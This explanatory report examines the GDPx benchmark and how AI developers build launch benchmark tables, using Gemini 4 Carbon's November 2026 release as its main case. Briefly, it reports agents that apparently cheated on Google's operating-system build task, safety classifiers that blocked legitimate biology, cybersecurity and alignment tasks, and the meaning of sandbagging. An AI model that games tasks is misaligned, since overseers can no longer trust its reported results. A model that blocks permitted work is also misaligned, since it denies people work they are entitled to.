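# GDPx results as a check on AI developers' launch benchmarks, November 2026

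## GDPx and the model launches of November 2026

GDPx tests how well AI systems do hard professional work in fields from chip design to law. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it on November 1, 2026, and gave Gemini 4 Carbon, then Google's newest model, a score of 10.9%. Four days earlier, Google had announced Carbon with a table of 17 tests, and Carbon came first on 15 of them, according to ClawBeat's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon tops the charts (for now)* (2026), which summarises a report in the newsletter The Rundown.

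The two figures measure different things. "First on 15 of 17" counts Carbon's wins over rival models. It doesn't show how much of each test Carbon got right, and a model can win a test with 11% if every rival does worse. The GDPx figure is the share of available credit Carbon earned, averaged over 11 fields of work. Comparing rank with rank is fairer and removes most of the apparent conflict. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, the benchmark's own website, lists Carbon second, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose 12.0% was the best score of any model at the release. The harder question is whether Carbon's high marks in Google's table and its 10.9% on GDPx can both be valid.

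### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so people can compare different models' results. In many older benchmarks, each task is a question with a short answer. GDPx tests AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. When a developer announces a new model, it usually publishes a launch table, which is a table or chart of benchmark scores, often including rival models' scores.

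A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file or search the web, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions, time and retries during a test. Whoever runs the test chooses all of these. The explainer *Understanding AI Benchmarks* lists some of the choices: whether the model can search the internet, whether its instructions include worked examples, whether it works in a loop or must submit its first output, and whether a small formatting error counts as a failure.

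The number of tries can change a score a lot even if the model stays the same. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model gets right at least once in k tries, and pass^k usually means the share that it gets right every time. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on each try at a task, and the tries are independent. In three tries, it has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4³) and about a 22% chance of succeeding every time (0.6³). A reader who sees either number without its label could badly misjudge the model.

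Harnesses also differ between the models in a single comparison. Artificial Analysis, another outside testing firm, published its launch-day results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon scored 59 on an index of coding agents when it ran inside Antigravity CLI, Google's coding tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's tool. The tools may account for some of that three-point gap, but readers can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

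Scores also depend on the grading method. Binary grading gives a task full credit or none, while partial grading gives credit for the portion done correctly. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book train tickets, a hotel, a hire car and a dinner table for a weekend away, and it gets everything right except the hotel, which it books for the wrong night. If each booking counts equally, the assistant scores 75% under partial grading but zero under binary grading, because the traveller has no room for the night. If it made one such mistake on each of a hundred trips, it would average 75% under partial grading and 0% under binary grading.

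The better measure depends on whether a person will check the bookings. If someone will, 75% is a decent guide to how much is left to fix; otherwise, the zero is closer to the truth. But binary scoring also loses information, because an assistant that books three things out of four gets the same mark as one that books nothing.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. This happens quickly. Palazzolo, in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*, describes researchers rushing to write harder tests as each new generation of models saturates the old ones. Headroom is the difference between the best current score and the highest possible score. The best score on GDPx was 12.0% on the day of its release, which left 88 points of headroom.

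SemiAnalysis regards this as the main attraction. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out that the top model on a new benchmark often scores over 50% from the start, and they name Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, as an example of saturation. That is a rather loose use of the word, since Artificial Analysis had Carbon in second place on the same benchmark with only 64% four weeks earlier. The leading models' scores may have risen a good deal in between, or "saturated" may mean only that their scores were close together. There doesn't seem to be an agreed threshold for saturation.

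GDPx leaves models room to improve, but a very hard test can also fail to separate them, because they all score near zero. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the post that introduced the benchmark, reports that practically every model scored exactly zero on the tasks in two of the 11 fields, finance and legal. Both fields use binary grading by default, so for its later report SemiAnalysis made an alternative leaderboard with partial grading to get some signal from them.

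### SemiAnalysis and the case for an outside tester

Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020 and is still its chief executive and chief analyst, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. The firm's main work is studying the supply chain behind AI, from chipmaking machines to data centers and the models that run in them, rather than testing language models. On its website, SemiAnalysis describes its subject as the gap between what companies say and what the supply chain shows.

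SemiAnalysis makes its money by selling its research in several forms. The best known is a newsletter with more than 318,000 subscribers. Both GDPx posts are for paying readers, but the leaderboard is open to anyone. Investors can buy a separate series of reports, called Core Research, with more direct readings of the stock market. The next tier up is the firm's industry models, large sets of data and forecasts licensed to institutions. One of them tracks more than 6,500 data center structures and the power each draws. SemiAnalysis also sells consulting and technical due diligence, which means checking a company's technology before someone invests in it.

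Before GDPx, SemiAnalysis already ran InferenceX, a benchmark that measures how well different AI chips and their software run finished models. The firm's reasoning for InferenceX is that static benchmarks go out of date quickly and that participants often submit software built specifically for the test, so a buyer learns little about performance in real use. Almost exactly the same reasoning applies to language models. In April 2026 the firm applied the same suspicion to developers' model scores in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), which set out to explain when readers can and can't trust benchmarks.

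Launch tables invite suspicion because the developer chooses which benchmarks to include and has an obvious interest in the results. It can also write the benchmarks. TechTalks' *Why AI benchmarks are broken* (2025) describes two cases from late 2025, in which OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of office work, Google DeepMind released the FACTS Benchmark Suite, and each company's models led on its own benchmark. This can happen without cheating, because a company that cares about a skill will tend to both train for it and build tests of it. The article also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

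An outside tester avoids part of this problem. SemiAnalysis has no competing model, and it gave the same tasks to models from all the main developers. Google also announced Carbon before GDPx was public, so it can hardly have chosen its training with the GDPx leaderboard in mind. For these reasons, people treat the 10.9% as a check on Google's table, even though the two contain different tests and the GDPx score could not confirm or refute any single row.

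Although SemiAnalysis has no model of its own, it still has a stake in the results. According to AI Engineer, its customers include AI companies, the kind of company it ranks. It also gains from a striking result, since "Even the best model scores just 12%" advertises a new benchmark better than a top score of 70% would. Kan and colleagues state openly that they want GDPx to be the best benchmark in the world for general agentic ability. The testers also had existing opinions about the models. Earlier in 2026, SemiAnalysis published a newsletter predicting the demise of Google's Gemini models, a forecast that Kan and colleagues withdrew in November with the words "Clearly we were wrong." They were pleased that the first GDPx ranking matched their own impressions of the models. That match is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence, because a test that people build around their own idea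 of hard work may well reproduce their idea of a good model.

Artificial Analysis also ranked Carbon first on its general index of nine tests on October 28, again with a score of 59, which supports Google's broad claim to have the strongest model of that week. But Carbon won only four of the nine tests outright, and it trailed in coding and knowledge work. SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis, two outside testers using different tasks, both found Carbon at or near the top, but neither found anything close to 15 wins in 17.

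### From Gemini 4 Argon to the second GDPx report

Google published benchmark scores for its autumn releases before most people could use the models. In the launch post *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Argon on September 30 as "rolling out soon". The wide release came on October 13, when paying subscribers got Argon in the Gemini app and in Google's search engine. Oberoi (2026) observed in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that users could only then test the competitive benchmark scores Google had shown two weeks earlier.

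Google also announced Carbon before making it generally available. On October 28, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as Google's strongest model, with particular strength in cybersecurity and long tasks. Google first gave access only to cybersecurity defenders in a gated program named Fairwind, then released the model generally on November 10 (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). For the 13 days in between, a company outside the program could not test whether Carbon deserved its place in the table and had to rely on figures from Google or the few outsiders with early access.

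GDPx launched inside that window, on November 1 according to SemiAnalysis, though the introductory post is dated November 2. The post's timestamp is 2 a.m. UTC, which was still the evening of November 1 in the United States, so the two dates probably mark the same event. SemiAnalysis evidently had access to Carbon before the public did. Kan and colleagues judged Carbon the only model "in the same ballpark" as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and were curious what others would think of it after the general release.

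By the time ordinary customers could use Carbon, it had lost its lead on the Artificial Analysis index, one of the indexes that had established its reputation. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and a sister model, Mythos 5.2, on November 9, and Franzen reported that Fable had taken first place on the index by the next day. A launch table shows the field on launch day, and in November 2026 the field changed about once a week.

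OpenAI followed on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Rojas also relays a launch claim of a 5.2-point gain over the previous Astra, at less than a third of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. In SemiAnalysis's criticism of that benchmark, Kan and colleagues object that its makers chose fields of work by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations, whereas GDPx concentrates on the fields where Kan and colleagues expect the strongest models to matter most. The two benchmarks may therefore overlap little in the professional work they test.

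Google launched another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18, one day after GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a cheaper way to get top-level coding and analysis. Google's launch comparison was also favourable, putting Neon ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on most of the listed tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces New Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* (2026).

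SemiAnalysis ran the new models through GDPx and published its second report on November 26. The best score had risen from 12.0% to 19.3% in under four weeks, with GPT-6.2 Astra now in first place. Carbon's score was still 10.9%, but it now ranked fifth.

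## How developers build a launch benchmark table

Before a developer can claim a result such as "first on 15 of 17", it chooses the tests, rival models and settings, and decides which scores to measure itself and which to copy from elsewhere. Each choice can change the result without anyone cheating. Google's Carbon table is a useful example because within two days several outsiders had reviewed it or published their own tests.

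### The tests

Google's choice of tests fits its pitch for Carbon as a model for security work and long tasks. Januschewsky (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon: Spitzenwerte, aber wieder nur für wenige*, covers three security scores from the launch post, which follow the order of a security team's work. Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find real vulnerabilities in software, 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether an attacker could use a flaw, and 71.0% on CWE-bench, which tests whether the model can repair the cause. Januschewsky looked for an independent rerun of these tests and found none.

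ClawBeat puts Carbon's biggest leads over GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 24 points for reasoning over long inputs, 12 for hacking, 11 for workflow automation and 8 for mathematics. Counting wins hides these differences, since a 24-point lead and a half-point lead each count as one win. The count also depends on how many rows each skill gets. If a developer whose model is strong in security includes three security tests instead of one, the model may gain two wins without being any better.

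Google kept two rows that Carbon lost. *Gemini 4 Carbon Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% to Carbon's 61.2% on FrontierSWE 2, a software engineering test, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.2% to Carbon's 81.5% on the offline version of OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a computer. A developer that wanted to win every row could have dropped both and announced 15 wins out of 15, though leaving out a prominent coding test might have attracted more attention than losing it.

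Sometimes a launch table includes a test that competitors' models can't run. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, includes a version of one test with a million tokens of input (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Google notes that this version doesn't fit into the context window of the other developers' models (the amount of text they can take in at once). A long context window is an advantage for some buyers, but a row like that doesn't show which model performs better on the same test.

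### Rival models and their settings

Most current models let the user choose how long they reason before they answer, and more reasoning usually gives better work. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a test of office work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks fourth at its "max" setting, with a rating of 1838, and twelfth at "xhigh", with 1742. A developer that compared its new model with Sonnet at the lower setting would be showing a much weaker rival under the same name.

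For Gemini 3 Deep Think, another earlier model, Google's *Model Evaluation* used rivals' results at their maximum reasoning setting where those existed, and otherwise the best results available. Google's own models got one attempt per task (pass@1) at default settings, and on small benchmarks Google averaged several runs to reduce the influence of luck. This rule is reasonable and favors rivals, within the limits of the results available for them. Google can run its own model on any test, but it has a rival's maximum-effort score only if somebody has already published one or Google pays to produce it.

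### Who ran the scores

The numbers in one row of a launch table often come from different experiments. For the Carbon table, Aleinikov found that Google had run its own models but taken most of its competitors' numbers from public leaderboards and system cards, the reports in which developers document a new model. Two scores in the same row can therefore come from different companies, each using a harness that suits its own model.

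Aleinikov considers the outside leaderboards and GraphWalks the cleanest comparisons in the table. GraphWalks tests reasoning over long inputs, and Google ran it on every model itself. This avoids mismatched harnesses, but it also means Google produced its rivals' scores. GraphWalks seems likely to be the row with the 24-point lead, Carbon's largest. If so, readers have to rely on Google for both scores in that comparison.

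A developer's table can also include many results from other organisations. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google linked to leaderboards run by several of them, including Artificial Analysis. It took its scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, which had verified them. Google itself computed Gemini's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Treating a launch table as a single source is therefore misleading. Each row needs its own footnote, and most readers will never open the document that contains the footnotes.

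Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its reruns of the same models. Most scores matched closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation was rare. This is decent evidence against the idea that developers made up their scores. But the comparison covers models from 2023 to 2025, and a multiple-choice science test leaves a developer few decisions to make, while testing an agent that works for hours using tools involves many more.

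A rerun also can't detect contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training. An honest outside tester would get the same inflated score as the developer. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges the problem. In August it began a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners, in which outsiders test a model on confidential questions that Google never sees. The trial used a Gemini Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, so this safeguard doesn't yet apply to the flagship launch tables.

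Footnotes can also affect price comparisons. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, points to a footnote under which Carbon's launch price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens will later rise to $4 and $20. Google gave no date for the increase. At the later price, Carbon costs the same per token as Claude Opus 5.5, so the claim that it costs half as much holds only until the price rises.

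### The effect of the harness

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments as it plays. On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness that OpenAI supplied.

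The main difference was that OpenAI's harness, unlike the standard one, carries the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. That change accounts for most or all of a 37-point gap, which is larger than the 32.5 points that separated GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5 on the standard harness. Digital Matters had earlier found gaps of up to 8.1 points on a coding leaderboard where the same models ran in different harnesses, so ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case.

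ARC Prize published both scores with labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, however, cited the small number of actions the model needed in the run with OpenAI's harness, without the standard score beside it.

The same thing happened with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 100% with the setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. Fable would therefore rank above Astra in a table of standard runs but below it in a table that used OpenAI's setup for Astra, even though every number in both tables would be correct.

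Which table is better depends on the reader's purpose. The standard harness is better for comparing models because no developer gets special treatment. But a company that has already chosen OpenAI, and can run the model with the same memory, may learn more from the 100% result.

Launch claims are harder for outsiders to check when the harness is built around a single demonstration. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examine Google's launch claim that agents had built an operating system from scratch. Google's harness for that run gave agents specialised roles, let them delegate work and included one agent to catch cheating. Rabanser and colleagues object that outsiders cannot tell whether Google had fitted the harness to this one project. Google also said the final run needed no further human guidance, but did not define what counted as guidance. It had redone the task after the agents appeared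 to cheat in an earlier run.

### Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2

The same questions apply to Anthropic. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in its comparison. The coding company Cognition released that test on October 27, 13 days before Fable launched on November 9. The test gives an agent a task in a real open-source software project and grades the result on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

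This is a good row to include in a launch table because another company wrote the test, Anthropic had little time to train for it, and a score of 49.1% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Still, "best in the comparison" depends on which models were compared, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days later.

Scores also depend on the benchmark's version. When Artificial Analysis tested Carbon in October, it used FrontierCode 1.1, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56% and Carbon 51%. A reader who compared Fable's 49.1% with those figures would conclude that Anthropic's newest model was worse than its older one. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index presents the same problem, because version 5 came out only the day before Carbon. Januschewsky warns that Argon's launch score came from version 4.3.2 and is on a different scale. The fair comparison is between Carbon's 59 and Argon's version 5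 score of 50.

### GDPval and its long life on release pages

OpenAI's GDPval, which has a different kind of score, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

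Since most of these products have no single correct answer, OpenAI had people compare them. For each of the 220 tasks it made public, professionals from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by a model and by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, so each model had nine comparisons per task. A model's headline score is the share of its work that graders judged at least as good as the expert's.

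The best model in the original paper scored 47.6% in comparisons with human work. The score depends partly on how good the human's work was, so it isn't the share of tasks the model completed to a professional standard. A model can win because the human's work was poor, or lose with usable work because the human's was excellent.

Human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because some responses contained clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

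GDPval scores also depend on the setup. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 percentage points. Prompting it to check its files and look at how they rendered raised its win rate by another 5 points. Before that change, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The first GDPval scores therefore depended partly on whether the prompt told the model to check its work.

Over a year later, GDPval or a test derived from it still appears on release pages. Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis cite the pages for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. GDPval appeals to developers because customers can easily understand a result like "as good as a professional in half of cases", and because developers can compare a new model with older ones on the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also designed the measure to avoid saturation. Once models overtake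 the human experts, testers can compare them with stronger models instead.

Artificial Analysis has done roughly that with GDPval-AA. It gives models a command line and a web browser, lets them work in many steps, and compares their results in blind pairs. It then uses the outcomes to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 on a leaderboard that includes models from November 2026. Carbon is 14th with 1733, or tenth if each model counts only once. On the usual Elo scale, the 133-point gap means judges would prefer Opus's work about two times out of three.

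Kan and colleagues think GDPval is badly out of date. They say "agents weren't really even a thing yet" when OpenAI released it on September 25, 2025, and argue that this shaped the tasks. They have a competing benchmark to promote, and the remark is an exaggeration. OpenAI's own models could search the web and run code in the original tests, and some tasks came with dozens of files.

But the criticism of GDPval's tasks is right, and Patwardhan and colleagues list the same weakness among their limitations. Each prompt contains the full context, and the model delivers its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback. In a real job, finding out what the client wants can be much of the work, and models did worse in an experiment that gave them less context. GDPval also excludes tasks that need proprietary software or conversations with other people. Artificial Analysis has given GDPval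 a modern harness, but this doesn't change the tasks, which a model can still finish without asking anyone for information.

### When a developer's own test favours a rival

Developers don't seem to write benchmarks simply to advertise themselves. When OpenAI published GDPval, a test of professional work, the top model in the original paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. OpenAI's models led by late 2025, as TechTalks described, but a year later none appears in the first 15 places on the GDPval-AA leaderboard.

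Google and Artificial Analysis published the Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark on November 10, the day Google released Carbon to the public. MKA tests office work that depends on visual material such as blueprints, medical scans and maps. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, describes 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. A rubric of about 70 yes-or-no checks scores each task, weighting factual accuracy at 75% and visual design at 25%.

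Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 73.3%, followed by Carbon with 71.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 71.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 69.3%. The grader was an OpenAI model. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, models often favour their own work, but this grader scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra below the other three.

Google's researchers treat the gap between the top three as noise. They are probably right, although this interpretation also benefits Google by turning a narrow loss into a tie. The same caution applies to Carbon's narrow wins. At launch, Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by one point and GPT-6 Astra by two on the Artificial Analysis index. Vals AI, another outside tester, gave Carbon 70.36% on its own index with a margin of error of 0.97 points, and two Claude models were within that margin.

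The announcement still contained some salesmanship. Google's blog post said Carbon was "#2 in quality" and cost a sixth as much per task as the top model, but didn't name that model. Google identified it as Fable in the 25-page technical report. The cost difference is large ($35.28 per task for Fable at list prices and $5.63 for Carbon), so Google could have named Fable in the post and still made a good case for Carbon.

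### Outside tests of Carbon at launch

Franzen, reporting for VentureBeat on launch day, wrote that Carbon ranked first on most of the common business benchmarks, in both Google's tests and outsiders'. But Franzen also noted that in the outside tests Carbon trailed several rivals on professional tasks and hallucinated more than Argon, meaning it more often gave a false answer when it didn't know the right one.

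The first weakness comes from AA-Briefcase, in which agents handle long business projects and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Carbon's rating was 126 points higher than Argon's but lower than those of Grok 4.7, Meta's Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. These are some of the outside results available within a day or so of the launch:

| Test | Tester | Carbon | Leading rival |
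|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5 | Artificial Analysis | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual knowledge) | Artificial Analysis | 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 62 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | Artificial Analysis | 1609 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 1678 |
| Vals Index (economically relevant tasks) | Vals AI, cited by Januschewsky | 70.36% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 70.85% |

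Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. But the published numbers are consistent with a rate that counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. If so, Carbon answered about 5% of all questions wrong and Argon about 2%. Carbon also answered 58% correctly, 10 points more than Argon. It attempted more questions, and most of the extra answers were correct.

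The overall score on this test appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, must have got about 65% right and 17% wrong. On that reading, Opus got more questions right than Carbon and would have ranked ahead if only right answers counted, but it finished behind because it gave wrong answers when it should have declined to answer.

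Google had reported nearly the opposite about Carbon and Argon. According to Januschewsky, Carbon made roughly half as many unsupported claims as Argon in Google's internal tests. Both findings could be true, because recalling facts from memory is different from staying within the evidence while doing a task. But Google published no technical report with the launch, so readers had no good way to find out what its tests had measured.

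## How GDPx turns 206 tasks into one score

GDPx is more uniform than a launch table because one tester gives every model the same 206 tasks. But SemiAnalysis averages the results in several stages, so a model with a headline score of 12% hasn't necessarily finished 12% of the tasks.

### From task to grade

Each GDPx task comes from one of 14 specialist data companies, which SemiAnalysis calls its data partners. Kan and colleagues explain that they needed experts in each field because the best models are now so strong. A non-expert can write a finance task that models fail, but the task may be hard for the wrong reasons. For example, the instructions might leave out a fact the agent needs, or the grading might reject a correct answer. SemiAnalysis checks the partners' tasks before adding them to the benchmark.

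Each model then attempts the task three times. Finance and legal tasks use binary grading by default, while some other domains allow partial credit. SemiAnalysis averages the attempts, so a model that passes a binary task once in three tries earns a third of the credit. Averaging is stricter than pass@3, which would count the task as solved, and more lenient than pass^3, which would count it as failed.

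Datacurve, the partner for software engineering, also publishes its own benchmark, DeepSWE, which gives some idea of what the partners produce. It contains 113 long programming tasks based on 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, which makes it less likely that a model saw them in training. The agent works alone on an isolated computer without internet access. A hand-written program then checks how the finished software behaves. If the task were to add a new export format, for example, the check might export some data and inspect the file, and any working code would pass. The GDPx software tasks are a separate set, and SemiAnalysis may grade them differently.

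Each task result has a small effect on a model's GDPx score. For example, a model that passes a binary cybersecurity task on one of three attempts earns 33% on that task. If the domain has 20 tasks, this adds 1.7 points to the model's cybersecurity score and 0.15 points to its GDPx score.

### The 11 domains

The table lists the domains and partners from the GDPx website, and the best model Kan and colleagues reported for each domain at launch. Each domain makes up one eleventh of the score (9.1%), and partners that share a domain split its weight equally.

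| Domain | Data partners | Weight of each partner | Best model at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Aria, Arcverex, Ergodex | 3.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Hardware design | Beautiful Machines | 9.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Quant trading | Third Moment | 9.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Biology | LatchBio | 9.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Software engineering | Datacurve | 9.1% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Recursive self-improvement | Extrapolate | 9.1% | GPT-6 Astra |
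| Materials science | ValenceForge, Emulated | 4.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Cybersecurity | Arithmetic | 9.1% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Alignment | Fleet | 9.1% | – |
| Finance | Living Context | 9.1% | Nearly all scored 0 |
| Legal | Chakra | 9.1% | Nearly all scored 0 |

Quant trading is buying and selling using mathematical models. Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, and alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Kan and colleagues don't name a winner in alignment.

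Despite its name, GDPx isn't a sample of the economy. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from sectors where the strongest models repay their high cost, not from the economy as a whole. They add in their second report that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, let alone that of a later, stronger model. If they are right, much of a benchmark that gave each industry its share of GDP would test work for which nobody will buy a top model.

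This is a reasonable way to choose domains, but it doesn't explain the equal weights. Materials science and software engineering probably won't bring in the same amount of AI revenue, yet points in the two domains count equally. The selection also leans towards computers and AI, with chip design, cybersecurity, software engineering, recursive self-improvement and alignment together making up 45% of the score. An insurer could learn something from the legal and finance results, but very little from the overall score.

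### Why 12% is not a completion rate

Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news report on the launch, mistakenly says that Opus 5.5 succeeded at only 12% of the tasks. That is the natural way to read the number, but there are several reasons it isn't a success rate.

The first is the weighting. GDPx weights domains equally, so a task counts for more in a domain with fewer tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two domains, one with 10 tasks and the other with 40, and a model completes five tasks in the small domain and four in the large one. It has completed nine of the 50 tasks, or 18%, but its domain scores are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. GDPx also weights partners equally within a domain. If one chip-design partner had supplied five tasks and another 20, a task from the first would be worth 0.6 points of the GDPx score and a task from the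 second 0.15.

The grading also means that a score doesn't show how many tasks a model completed. Under partial grading, a model can earn credit on many tasks without finishing any of them. Even in a purely binary domain, SemiAnalysis averages three attempts, so a score of 12% could come from a model that passes the same 12% of tasks every time and never passes the others, or from one that passes 36% of tasks exactly once in three tries. A company would treat these two models quite differently, because only the first is reliable on any of the tasks.

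Almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and legal, which together make up 2/11 of the score. If Opus 5.5 was one of them, its 12.0% came entirely from the other nine domains, where it averaged 14.7% (12.0 × 11/9). The same calculation gives Carbon an average of 13.3%. A domain in which every model scores zero doesn't change the ranking, but it shrinks all the scores and the gaps between them.

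An average of 14.7% is still low, but the correction means that the 12% doesn't describe performance on any particular kind of work. Kan and colleagues found that all the leading models were "spiky", meaning much better in some domains than in others. Models from the same family sometimes had similar spikes, which suggests that the spikes are at least partly real, since chance alone would be unlikely to favour the same domains in related models.

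### The launch leaderboard

SemiAnalysis tested 20 models for the launch. Kan and colleagues list these 13 scores on the website:

| Rank among the 13 | Model | Developer | GDPx score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 12.0% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10.9% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.6% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 9.0% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 8.5% |
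| 6 | GPT 6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 8.4% |
| 7 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 8.2% |
| 8 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 7.3% |
| 9 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 6.8% |
| 10 | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 5.4% |
| 11 | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 5.1% |
| 12 | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 3.9% |
| 13 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 2.7% |

No model led in every domain. Opus led in three, and Carbon and Astra led in two each. Kan and colleagues write that Astra won "convincingly" in recursive self-improvement, whereas Carbon only edged ahead in software engineering.

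Carbon beat both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at software engineering on GDPx, but it lost to Astra on FrontierSWE 2 in Google's launch table and trailed Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' coding index. Different tasks and harnesses could explain the reversal, but so could luck, because a single GDPx domain contains few tasks.

### The effect of safety classifiers

Some low scores result from safety classifiers rather than a lack of ability. Developers use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, but a legitimate task in biology or cybersecurity can look like one. If the task is blocked, the model loses credit even if it could have done the work. Kan and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Alignment researchers often study how models misbehave, and a classifier might well mistake that for an attempt to cause the misbehavior.

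Kan and colleagues write that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have "sandbagged" scores for this reason. They mean only that the filters held the scores down, not that the models underperformed on purpose, which is what sandbagging usually means in AI safety.

The effect of classifiers could be large compared with the gaps at the top of the leaderboard. If a model could score 20% in biology but a classifier blocked half of the tasks it would have solved, the model would lose 10 points in biology and 0.9 points overall. Carbon's lead over Astra was 1.3 points. Kan and colleagues think Carbon probably came first in biology because its classifiers are weaker, so some of its lead over Astra may reflect Google's safety policy rather than the model's ability.

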